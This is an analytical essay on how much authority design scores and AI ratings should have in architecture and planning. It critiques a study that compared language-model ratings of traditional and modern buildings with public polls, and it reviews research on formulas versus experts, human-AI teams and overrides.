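In *AI Judging Architecture for Well-Being*, Boys Smith and Salingaros (2025) argue against expert authority. Boys Smith founded Create Streets, a British social enterprise that argues for more traditional streets and buildings. Salingaros is a mathematician who edited *The Nature of Order* by the architect Christopher Alexander. They argue that architectural training teaches people to accept buildings that put the body under stress, so expert ratings mostly reflect conformity to a style. They also argue that everyone else has to live with the results and has consistent taste. In the trade magazine *Building Design*, Boys Smith calls the idea that design is in the eye of the beholder "nonsense".

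To find out whether language models would side with the public, they used three British proposals on which Create Streets had already commissioned polls from Deltapoll. Each poll compared the official design with a more traditional alternative. Create Streets' *Orchard House Saved?* (2024) covers Marks & Spencer's plan to demolish its 1930 store on Oxford Street in London. Deltapoll showed 3,130 adults the planned replacement and an alternative that kept the old façade and extended it. For the *Bath Stadium preference survey* (2023), Deltapoll asked 1,061 adults about a rugby stadium. For *Creating viaducts* (2024), it asked 1,977 about a railway viaduct near Solihull, where the alternative had red brick arches.

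Majorities of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters preferred the traditional design in all three polls, as did majorities of richer and poorer respondents. Officials had been more comfortable with the designs that lost. Cramp (2023) reported in *Decision on Balsall Common HS2 viaduct deferred* that town planners recommended the viaduct for approval while residents called it "hideous". No statutory consultee (a body the council must consult) objected to the official stadium, according to Nicholas Pearson Associates, a consultancy that worked on it.

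Boys Smith and Salingaros gave ChatGPT the same pairs of images and two sets of criteria. The first set is ten feelings a building might produce: beauty, calmness, coherence, comfort, empathy, intimacy, reassurance, relaxation, visual pleasure and well-being. For each feeling, the model gave one point to the design that would produce more of it.

The second set is Alexander's fifteen properties of "living geometry", which he believed natural forms and well-loved buildings share. Several describe how parts relate: levels of scale (parts of many sizes, from the whole front down to the mouldings), strong centres, local symmetries, alternating repetition and echoes. Thick boundaries, deep interlock, contrast, gradients and roughness mostly concern edges and surfaces. The rest are good shape, positive space, the void, inner calm and "not-separateness", which roughly means that a building belongs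 to its surroundings. For each property, the design that clearly had more of it earned a point, and neither earned one if they were close. The researchers then rescaled the two totals to add up to 100%. The brick viaduct won on geometry by 10 points to 1, or 91%.

| Proposal | Model's score for the traditional design, ten feelings | Model's score, fifteen properties | Public preference, traditional v official |
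|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street store | 100% | 100% | 79% v 17% |
| Bath stadium | 90% | 100% | 72% v 28% |
| Solihull viaduct | 100% | 91% | 69% v 28% |

The public figures come from the paper, but Create Streets' own report on the stadium gives 74% to 26%. A second model, Qwen, checked ChatGPT's answers and made one substantial change, lowering the store's score on feelings to 80%.

Boys Smith and Salingaros emphasize that the model gave 90–100% where the polls gave roughly 70–80%. They suggest that the criteria may be more accurate than a poll, because people come to like what they see often, even if it is bad for them. But the poll figure is the share of people who prefer a design, while the model's figure is the share of criteria on which the design does better. A design that is slightly better on all ten feelings scores 100%, even if three people in ten prefer the other one. Treating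 the gap as the public's error also means that no poll could count against the criteria, because agreement would confirm them and disagreement would show that people misjudge their own stress.

### What three pairs can show

Random guessing would match the public on all three pairs one time in eight. Always choosing the traditional design would match on all three, and so would always choosing the image on the right, because the poll winner was on the right in every pair and the researchers didn't swap the order. They ran the store comparison many times, but repeating one pair shows only that the model is consistent about that pair.

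The consistency is also less impressive than it sounds. On the ten feelings, all ten models counted chose the traditional store, but eight were versions of ChatGPT or Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K1.5 gave inconsistent results and are not in the count. Boys Smith and Salingaros attribute this to opinions about style in those models' training data. They then gave Gemini a longer prompt telling it to ignore stylistic trends and rely on scientific research, and over ten runs it favoured the traditional store by an average of 7.3 to 2.7, with one tie. The new prompt may have corrected a bias, but rewriting a prompt after a model gives inconsistent results also removes evidence against the method.

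The models may have seen the polls, too, because the images and results were online. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, it denied any influence, but a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. Its denial about the store used the phrase "graph-paper façade", which Boys Smith had used in Create Streets' report, and its denial about the stadium mentioned the viaduct debate. The question about the store named the project, so ChatGPT may have picked up the phrase only at that point.

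A more basic worry is that the criteria favour traditional buildings from the start. Boys Smith and Salingaros accept that the fifteen properties are more common in classical and traditional architecture than in modernist designs. They reply that this isn't bias, because early modernists chose to abandon features that are good for people. That would be a good reply if separate research showed that each property improved health, but they describe their own findings as correlational. Three pairs that each compare a traditional design with a modern one also can't show whether people prefer healthy geometry or old styles. Pairs of modern buildings could separate the two preferences. Brown and Gifford's laypeople gave the Bank of China Tower, a faceted glass skyscraper, 7.67 out of 10, so a useful test would be whether the criteria rank it above the modern buildings that the same people disliked.

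The researchers' best answer to the charge of bias is a much simpler prompt, which asked ChatGPT only which image was friendlier, without mentioning Alexander or style. ChatGPT chose the poll winner in all three pairs, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, Perplexity and Qwen3. This makes it less likely that the wording of the criteria produced the result, although the pairs and their left-right order were unchanged. Friendliness is still only a partial measure of what people like. In Brown and Gifford's data, its correlation with the public's liking for a building was 0.47, compared with 0.71 for meaningfulness. Architects also tended to like buildings that other architects found friendly, with a correlation of 0.43, so part of their disagreement with the public seems to be about which buildings are friendly.

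Boys Smith chairs Create Streets, which commissioned the polls and designed the winning viaduct itself and the winning store with the architect Francis Terry. In its favour, it used an outside polling firm, labelled the store and viaduct designs only "Image A" and "Image B", and published the full results. Stamps and Nasar found the same preference long before, so the direction of the results is believable. Their size is less certain, partly because respondents were asked to assume "all other things being equal". Create Streets says that brick would add millions to the cost of the viaduct, though it considers this small for a project of around £100 billion. Global Construction Review's *A colosseum for Bath* reports that the alternative stadium's designer admitted it would cost more than the club could afford. A score that matches these polls predicts which picture people like, but they might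 choose differently if they had to pay.

Boys Smith and Salingaros call their study a "proof of concept" and say that three cases are too few to generalise from. That description fits the model results, but Brown and Gifford's findings already support the case against substituting architects' judgment for the public's, independently of those results.

### The case for discretion

The planning theorists Rittel and Webber, who argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good, would object even to a perfect measure of public taste. They contrasted the "wicked" problems of planning with "tame" problems such as equations and chess puzzles, where anyone who knows the rules can check a solution. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because people describe it differently depending on the solution they have in mind. On Oxford Street, the problem might be an outdated shop,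 a threat to a historic street or the carbon that demolition would waste, and each description leads to a different building.

Rittel and Webber also held that answers to such problems are better or worse rather than true or false. Many people are entitled to judge an answer, but none of them has the authority to set the rule for what counts as correct. Planners can't learn by harmless trial and error, because a viaduct affects the people around it as soon as it goes up. If Rittel and Webber are right, training a score on anyone's verdicts means adopting one side's view of what the problem is. For example, polling people on two façades treats the dispute over Oxford Street as one about façades.

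Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject Rittel and Webber's idea of wicked problems on philosophical and practical grounds and argue that policy researchers already had better accounts of public problems. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* attributes the idea to outdated pessimism about social science but agrees that templates and simple rules can't easily solve complex problems. The critics have a point, because a planner who calls a whole problem wicked may stop measuring its measurable parts. Engineers can estimate the carbon that demolition would waste, and pollsters can count the people who like each façade. Rittel and Webber are more convincing about the next step, when someone has to decide how much carbon a more popular façade is worth.

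The Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI), the British planners' professional body, wants planners to take that step. In *What Aristotle tells us about AI and the planning profession*, Slade, who heads the RTPI's practice and research, uses Aristotle's distinction between scientific knowledge, technical skill and phronesis, the practical wisdom to use both well in a particular case. He argues that planning gets its legitimacy from pursuing "a shifting and subjective public interest", so good decisions often need people to consider subjective, creative and emotional matters openly. He worries that authorities will redesign their procedures to suit AI and process applications faster while the quality of development falls. In the RTPI's *AI tool for planning must support, not replace planners’ discretion*, chief executive Victoria Hills accepts AI for administrative tasks and gathering evidence,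 but not as a substitute for professional judgment.

The Institute represents the people whose discretion is at stake, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its argument establishes only that somebody has to weigh subjective matters, not that planners weigh them well or that their taste should count for more than residents'. The emphasis on openness is the most persuasive part, because people can challenge a decision more easily when the planner has written down how she weighed heritage against new homes. A planner who refuses a scheme as "out of character" without explaining why is as opaque as any model.

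### When planners disagree

Marks & Spencer received permission to demolish its Oxford Street store in 2021, but the Secretary of State, Michael Gove, then took over the decision. A planning inspector held a two-week inquiry and recommended approval, but Gove refused permission in July 2023, citing the waste of an existing building and harm to the setting of historic neighbours such as Selfridges. The High Court upheld the company's challenge on five of six grounds. Gove's successor, Angela Rayner, then allowed the demolition, according to the Twentieth Century Society's *Rayner overturns M&S Oxford Street decision and gives permission for demolition*.

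Software trained on planning decisions would have learned to rate this scheme as bad if its data stopped at the end of 2023, and as good if the data included Rayner's later decision. The design that won permission lost the poll by 79% to 17%.

Disagreement like this can mean that someone made a mistake. The court's ruling suggests that errors of law played a part here, and planners can also misread drawings or judge the same file differently on a busy day. Applicants shouldn't have to depend on that kind of luck, and a score that pools many planners' judgments would reduce it. But planners who agree on every fact can still disagree, because one cares more about carbon and another about investment in the high street. Pooling their judgments then hides the conflict. The architects' 2.44 and the public's 7.26 for the Disney headquarters average 4.85, a middling score that reflects neither group's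 view.

If planners record their findings of fact separately from the weight they give each one, an office can see whether they disagree about the facts or the weights. If the findings differ, better measurement will help. If only the weights differ, someone with the authority to set them must decide. In public planning, that is usually an elected politician or someone who answers to one. Politicians have this authority because voters can remove them, not because they judge more accurately than planners.

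### Choosing a standard

The public is a sensible standard for how a building looks from the street, because passers-by can't avoid seeing it. The developer still has to choose which public. Most of the 1,977 adults in the viaduct poll will never see the viaduct. People nearby will see it every day, but the project let them vote only on finishes and patterns, not on whether to have brick arches. Balfour Beatty VINCI's *Local residents choose design details for HS2's Balsall Common viaduct* reports that 203 people voted, after around 4,500 invitations to local events, and that 73% chose a highly polished parapet. Preferences can also vary with age. The traditional stadium in Bath appealed to 84% of people over 65 but 61% of those aged 18 to 24, who will probably live with it for longer.

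Users' judgment is a better standard for how well a building works. People who have spent a winter in a flat know whether it is dark or noisy, so surveys of residents in finished schemes are more useful here than reactions to a picture. But users aren't the only people affected. For example, the arches of the Solihull viaduct will dominate the neighbours' view, though passengers crossing it won't see them.

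Experts should set the standard on matters that a layperson can't judge from a picture, such as whether a structure is sound or whether another business could easily reuse a shop. A client who wants an original building may also reasonably prefer architects' taste to the public's. But the developer shouldn't use architects' ratings as a substitute for asking residents.

Adopted policy, such as a council's local plan, has some democratic backing, and applicants can read it before they start drawing. It works well for a height limit but badly for a phrase such as "good design". Richardson, in *Why Nicholas Boys Smith’s ideas still matter*, notes that it isn't clear what the British government means by those words. Whoever turns them into criteria for software is making policy, perhaps without anyone noticing. People may also disagree with the policy itself. Create Streets, which wanted to make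 homes possible on the Oxford Street site, complains that Westminster's local plan discourages them.

Often the best choice is to report several scores side by side, each labelled with the group whose judgment it is meant to match. The Disney headquarters would then get 2.44 from architects and 7.26 from the public, and a client could anticipate the disagreement. This costs more, because each score needs its own panel and its own test of agreement. It also lets everyone quote the number that suits them, so the developer should write down which standard applies to each question before seeing any results. At Alkmaar, the standards might be the judgment of neighbours for the view from the street, residents of similar schemes for the comfort of the homes, and traffic engineers for the access road, with the site's rules deciding the number of floors. If the sunny layout then scores well with residents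 and badly with neighbours, the developer will at least know whom the choice favours.

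## Deciding how much authority a score gets

A score that has passed its tests can still be wrong about a particular layout, and so can the architect. The developer has to decide in advance which to follow when they differ. Researchers have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s, mostly on predictions about people, and the formulas have done better than most professionals expect.

### The case for letting scores prevail

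In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Burgess. He listed 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would do well on parole. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe this as the earliest such comparison they know of.

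Meehl's 1954 book covered about 20 comparisons between experts and formulas, and experts were clearly better in none of them. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies, with outcomes ranging from medical diagnoses to bankruptcies. They counted a difference only if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The eight studies that favored experts had nothing obvious in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10% in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of this meta-analysis.

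The formulas were often very simple. A linear model multiplies each fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) found that the exact weights in a score hardly matter if each fact counts in the right direction and all the facts are on a common scale. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but equal weights also beat the average judge in the four other data sets that Dawes reports.

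His explanation is that people are good at picking out what matters in a case but bad at combining it into an overall judgment. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did.

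An office could divide its work in the same way. The architect would choose the features to judge, such as privacy, noise and shade in the gardens, and rate each layout on them. A formula would then add up the ratings. This would use much of her expertise, but she would give up the final verdict, which many professionals would consider the most important part of their job.

Professionals might reply that they use both statistics and judgment. Grove and Meehl answer that a dental school can't both admit and reject the same applicant, so when the two methods disagree, the school has to choose one. Professionals also object that statistics are irrelevant to a unique case. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a patient who wants to know how often an operation works and is told that percentages don't matter because every patient is unique. Every site is unique too, but a client would still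 want to know how often the architect's hunches about similar sites have been right.

### Broken legs

Meehl allowed an important exception for cases where someone knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible will ignore the formula, even though there may be nothing wrong with it. Most data sets include too few broken legs for a formula to take them into account, but anyone can see that the injury will keep him at home.

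Designers sometimes learn facts that the scoring software may not have. A survey might find a sewer under the spot where the top-ranked layout puts its apartment building, or the council might approve a tower next door that will shade every solar panel. If the software doesn't have that information, the architect should override the ranking. A sense that the layout feels cramped may also be correct, but it is an overall impression, and formulas have usually matched or beaten impressions of that kind. An office can tell the two kinds of reason apart by asking whether a colleague could check the fact, and whether the architect would have called it decisive before she saw the ranking.

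People also tend to find too many "broken leg" exceptions. Dawes describes a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis that outperformed the clinicians tested against it. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried it, then dropped it because it made obvious errors. Clinicians make errors too, but theirs often look reasonable at the time, and only someone who keeps a tally can see the formula's advantage. If the same exception keeps turning up, the office should add it to the software. For example, it should add a drainage map to the model after a third unexpected sewer.

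### From prediction to design

The parole board could find out later whether a prisoner had reoffended. Some design questions can also be checked later, such as which layout will sell for more or which office will use less energy, and the research applies fairly well to these. But no later event will show whether a town square is good, because people may see how it is used and still disagree.

Dawes suggested that when nobody can measure the outcome, people can still list the factors that probably improve it and add them up. For a square, these might include seating, shade, and shops that open onto it. A sum like this treats every proposal alike, and everyone can see how it works. But without a measured outcome, nobody can show how accurate either the sum or the architect is, so the decision has to rest on other things, such as consistency, openness, and who is entitled to choose.

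Dawes's simple sums also require each factor to push the result in the same direction whatever the other factors are. Design does not meet this condition. A larger window improves a dark north-facing room but may overheat a west-facing one, and a narrow street can feel intimate between three-storey houses but oppressive between ten-storey blocks. More complex software can represent these interactions, but it needs far more outcome data to learn them than a developer with forty past schemes has.

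A third difference is that the experts in these studies judged cases they couldn't change. An architect who dislikes the shade in the dense layout can take a floor off the apartment building or move it to the other side of the site, and the result may be better than both original options. The research on prediction provides little evidence about this part of her work. A developer could choose between finished layouts by score alone and still leave the architect free to draw better ones.

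### People and machines together

If formulas and experts use different information, a person who sees the score before deciding might do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this idea on 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of people or AI did better alone. Adding AI therefore helped people, but using only the better of the two would have given better results on average.

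On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. On creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, they did better by 0.19. The creative gain is estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work suits collaboration because it combines insight with routine work that AI can do well. In design, choosing the best of three layouts is a decision task, and drawing a fourth is a creative task.

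It also mattered who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
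| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits the bird and hotel results. It suggests that the architect should have the last word on questions where she has tested better than the score, and that giving her the last word elsewhere may do harm.

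The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found much the same pattern, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain mistakes. Results also vary so much between studies that the average is a poor predictor for any particular office. Still, two largely separate sets of studies now give little support to the assumption that a decision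 improves whenever a person has the final say.

The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The finding is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. Still, it fits the earlier results, and an office can easily act on it. The software could calculate daylight and check exits while the architect judges the entrance sequence and the view from the street, and neither would score the other's work.

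### What happens when people override

Some of the best evidence on overrides at work comes from hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked, so the score was advisory. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired.

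The typical worker stayed only 99 days, and the firms wanted people who would stay longer. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with job tenures 6–7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed at least as long. Green applicants who were passed over and hired in a later month also stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants the same managers had hired as exceptions.

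Managers might have been accepting shorter tenure to get more skilled workers, but where the researchers could measure output per hour, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers. A more serious problem is that the researchers couldn't see job offers. If a green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception in the data even though the manager didn't choose to make one. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every job, so this explanation is less likely, but still possible. The study shows that exceptions were bad on average in these firms, though some may still have been excellent.

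Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, lets an algorithm set its discounts each week, and category managers can override them. The algorithm's discount is like a default score, although it sets a price rather than judging a design. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked some of the managers' changes without telling them. Their first experiment covered about 33,000 products and included only the half of the overrides that Zalando's software predicted would do worst. Blocking them raised profit on those products by 237%, a large percentage partly because some of the products would otherwise have earned very little.

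The second experiment blocked every override in the treatment group, across the whole range of products. Revenue on the affected products fell by 38%. Profit did not change significantly overall, but blocking the overrides that the software rated in the better half reduced it. Managers knew about new trends before they appeared in the sales data, but they set the same discount in every country, which the algorithm didn't have to do.

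Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, and two weeks is a short time to judge discounts, which are partly meant to clear stock before the season ends. But the random assignment makes this better evidence than the hiring study. The study also suggests a policy between allowing all overrides and banning them. An office could let most through and send the ones that look worst to a second person.

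Overrides also seem to be most useful where the software has little history to learn from. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) reports that overrides at a car-parts retailer reduced profits overall, but that merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. If design is similar, an architect deserves more freedom to override a score on the firm's first timber tower than on its thirtieth brick terrace. Some overrides have little to do with knowledge, though. *Believing in Analytics*, a study of clearance prices at the fashion chain Zara, describes how managers who don't trust a pricing tool tend to stick with what they did before.

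### The override rule

Suppose a designer's judgment and a score are each used to make 100 choices between two designs, and it later becomes clear which design in each pair was right.

| | Designer right | Designer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Score right** | 60 | 20 |
| **Score wrong** | 10 | 10 |

Always following the score gives 80 right choices, and always following the designer gives 70. They disagree on 30 pairs. The score is right on 20 of those and the designer on 10. If the score stands unless the designer overrides it, then:

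right choices = 80 + correct overrides − wrong overrides

If she overrides the score 12 times and is right 8 times, the total is 80 + 8 − 4 = 84, which is higher than the score's 80 or her own 70. If she picks 12 of the 30 disagreements at random, she will be right about 4 times and wrong about 8, for a total of about 76. Overriding in all 30 would give 70, and overriding only when she is right would give 90. In all these cases she is less accurate overall than the score, but she can still improve on it if she can tell when she is right.

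When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an override is worthwhile if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The designer in this example is right in only a third of her disagreements with the score, so disagreement alone doesn't justify an override. She needs a reason specific to the case, such as a sewer under the apartment building, that at least doubles her odds of being right, from 1 to 2 up to even. Feeling sure is probably not enough, because she may well have felt sure in many of the 20 cases she got wrong.

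Costs are often unequal. Let p be the probability that the designer is right in a given disagreement. Let D be the loss if she overrides a score that was right, and S the loss if she follows a score that was wrong. Overriding is better when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the loss it is likely to cause:

p × S > (1 − p) × D, which gives p > D / (D + S)

If a wrong override and wrongly following the score do equal damage, a designer should override only when she is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong override does three times as much damage, this threshold rises to 75%. The designer who was correct in 8 of 12 overrides, or 67%, then does more harm than good, because her 8 correct overrides prevent 8 units of loss and her 4 wrong ones cause 12. If wrongly following the score is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and even a designer who is right only one time in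 three should override whenever she disagrees with the score.

An office has to estimate p from its own records, and a short record can mislead. Someone who chose at random which 12 of the 30 disagreements to override would get 8 or more right only about 3 times in 1,000, so this designer almost certainly knows something that the score doesn't reflect. But her overrides improve results only if they are right more than half the time, and coin flips would get at least 8 out of 12 right about 19% of the time. If she kept up the same rate and got 24 out of 36 right, the chance of doing at least that well with coin flips would be about 3%. The office should log each override, with the reason and the eventual result, and gather a few dozen before changing her authority much.

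The results can be hard to collect. Zalando could block overrides at random and compare sales, and a web team can show both versions of a page, but an office can't build two housing schemes on the same site and compare them. For buildings, it may have to rely on blind comparisons by experts or residents, despite their limits, and accept that its estimate of p is rough.

### Matching authority to the decision

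The override rule works only if people know roughly how accurate the score is, how serious each mistake would be, and what would count as being right. Five questions help them establish this and decide how much authority to give the score.

| Question | Advisory | Default | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurability:** how much of what people want does the score measure? | A small or disputed part | Most of it, with known gaps | The whole requirement |
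| **Feedback:** how soon do results show who was right? | After many years, or never | Within a project or two | Within days, or a long record already exists |
| **Reversibility:** can someone undo a wrong choice? | No | At some cost | Cheaply |
| **Harm:** what would a wrong override do? | Little damage | Damage that money can repair | Injury or death |
| **Values:** do people want different things? | Yes, and nobody has settled it | They share a target but expect exceptions | No, or someone with authority has settled it |

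The answers for one decision will often fall in different columns, and averaging them would be a mistake. The question about unsettled values should come first, because a more accurate score can't settle them. The question about severe harm comes next, because such harm can push the threshold for an override close to 0% or 100%. The other three questions matter most when neither of these determines how much authority the score gets.

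#### A fire exit

Suppose software fails an exit as too narrow, but the architect thinks it is wide enough. If letting a dangerous exit through is 100 times as bad as widening a safe one, she should override the software only if she is more than 99% sure. Hardly anyone can be that sure by eye. Most buildings never have a serious fire, so she has had little chance to learn from her own mistakes. The building code is likely to draw on far more fires than she will ever see. So she should not be able to override the software.

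The calculation changes if the software passes the exit and she thinks it is unsafe. Wrongly overriding the software would then lead at worst to an unnecessary redesign, so she is justified in stopping even if she puts the chance that the exit is unsafe at just over 1%. The check should be binding when it fails a design and advisory when it passes one. A building official or another independent reviewer should have the power to correct misreadings, as with the cupboard doors that failed an exit rule, because the architect has a deadline to meet. The law also limits what a binding score may decide without a person.

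#### A daylight target

A client wants every living room to reach a certain level of daylight, and a ground-floor flat fails the simulation because the balcony above it is deep. Simulations measure daylight fairly well, but people also want balconies, privacy and rooms that stay cool in summer. Either mistake, a dim room or a balcony too shallow for a table, will last for decades. Neither is clearly worse, so the threshold stays near one half, and a default score makes sense.

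The architect might write that the model still includes a warehouse next door that the owner will demolish in spring. This is a "broken leg", a decisive fact the model lacks, and the office can confirm it with a phone call. If she writes that residents of an earlier scheme valued deep balconies more than extra light, her reason is about values, and the client should weigh it. If she writes only that the room will feel bright enough, the score should stand. If the building code sets the daylight level, she has to ask the authority that enforces the code for any exception.

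#### A web button

A well-known dispute over a score in interface design concerned a shade of blue at Google. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in kottke.org's *posts about Doug Bowman*, the designer Jamie Divine had chosen a toolbar blue that everyone on his team liked. A product manager tested a greener shade and found users were more likely to click on it. Marissa Mayer, then a Google executive, first chose a shade halfway between the two and later had her staff test 41 gradations.

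When Douglas Bowman, Google's first visual designer, resigned, he cited the test in *Goodbye, Google* (2009), a post on his site Stopdesign. He also described having to prove whether a border should be three, four or five pixels wide. He argued that data had become "a crutch for every decision" and kept the company from making daring designs, but he said he couldn't fault Google for relying on data, given its success and the money at stake.

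For a single button, the table supports Google's reliance on testing. The company can count clicks within days, change the colour back in minutes, and do very little harm in the meantime. With so many users, even a tiny improvement may be worth a lot. Manchester Digital's *Why Google has 200m reasons to put engineers over designers* reports a claim by Dan Cobley, who ran Google UK, that a new shade of blue for advertising links brought in an extra $200 million a year. Cobley gave that figure at a public event without the supporting test results, but even a tenth of it would pay for a lot of testing.

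Testing that many shades can mislead a team, though. If all 41 worked equally well and the team compared 40 of them with the current one at the usual 5% significance level, about two would appear to differ by chance. The top shade in the first round will also tend to look better than it is. The team should test the winner against the current shade again, with new users, before treating the result as binding.

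Bowman's broader objection still holds. A series of small tests can find the best version of the existing page but may never reach a very different, better page, because the first steps towards it lower the score. Irene Au, who was Google's director of user experience, partly agreed. In TechRadar's *The secrets of Google's design team*, she defended the company's experiments but said that data is better for refining an established concept than for finding a new direction. A team could therefore let the test decide the shade of a button but treat its result as advice in a redesign.

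Clicks also measure what Google wants more directly than what users want. Someone who clicks on more advertising links may have found more useful products, or may have mistaken more advertisements for search results. The company can't learn from the test which of these it should care about. A small site might need months to detect any difference between two border widths. Its owner should let the designer choose without asking for proof, because a test would cost more than the best border could earn.

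#### A civic façade

Scores for a new town hall's façade belong in the advisory column on almost every row of the table. The building will stand for generations, and if the public and architects disagree about the façade, no later result will show that one side was right. The council answers to voters, so it should choose the design after considering the scores and the architect's advice.

The council can still use Dawes's approach for part of the job. He describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Each side called its own ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the policymakers settled on three aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and not endangering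 bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each aim but did not decide how much each aim mattered.

The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman gave all three criteria the same weight. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the one in use and less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. This was partly luck, because the available bullets included one that improved on the old one in every respect. Equal weights are also a value judgment, and they can be hard to defend when gaining on one criterion means losing on another.

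For the town hall, councillors could list what they want from the façade, such as a clear entrance, a good fit with the square, low upkeep and public appeal. An engineer would estimate the upkeep, a panel of residents would compare the pictures, and the architect would explain how each design relates to the square. The councillors can then drop any design that does worse than another on every criterion. If the remaining choice is between a popular brick front and a plainer one that costs half as much to maintain, they will have to vote on it.

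## Showing scores to designers without steering them

The councillors choosing a façade for the town hall are free to ignore every score, but the way they see the scores can still change the vote. Suppose the first slide gives design B 82 out of 100, and the pictures come afterwards. The councillors will look at the other designs with that number in mind, and anyone who prefers design A will feel she has to explain herself. An advisory score shown this way can come close to being a default score without any change in the rules.

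### How a visible score shifts a judgment

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Experience doesn't seem to reduce anchoring much. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) found that estate agents who toured a house valued it more highly when they had seen a higher listing price.

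Unlike the wheel, a design score usually carries some information, so moving towards it isn't always a mistake. Psychologists measure the movement as the weight a person gives to advice:

weight = (final judgment − first judgment) / (score − first judgment)

If an architect would have rated a layout's privacy at 4 out of 10 on her own, but settles on 6 after seeing a score of 8, she has given the score a weight of 0.5. That weight is about right if the score is as accurate as her own rating and its errors are different from hers. If the score is no more informative than a random number, any weight above zero makes her judgment worse on average. Nobody can calculate the weight if she saw the score before forming a view, and she may not know how much it changed her rating.

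A designer who sees an AI's score may also count the same evidence twice. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) reports on an MIT model of human-AI teams that identifies when an AI assistant will make a team less accurate. According to *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026), this happens when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Suppose an architect and an AI judge each pick the better of two schemes 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree, because 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If both rely on the same flattering rendering and always make the same mistakes, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree, although the agreement feels just as reassuring.

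The review form can also add pressure to follow the ranking. If a box for reasons opens only when the architect departs from the ranking, disagreeing takes ten minutes instead of one click. That extra work is appropriate for a default score but not for an advisory one. Even without the box, an advisory score often comes with a written explanation, which she may feel obliged to rebut.

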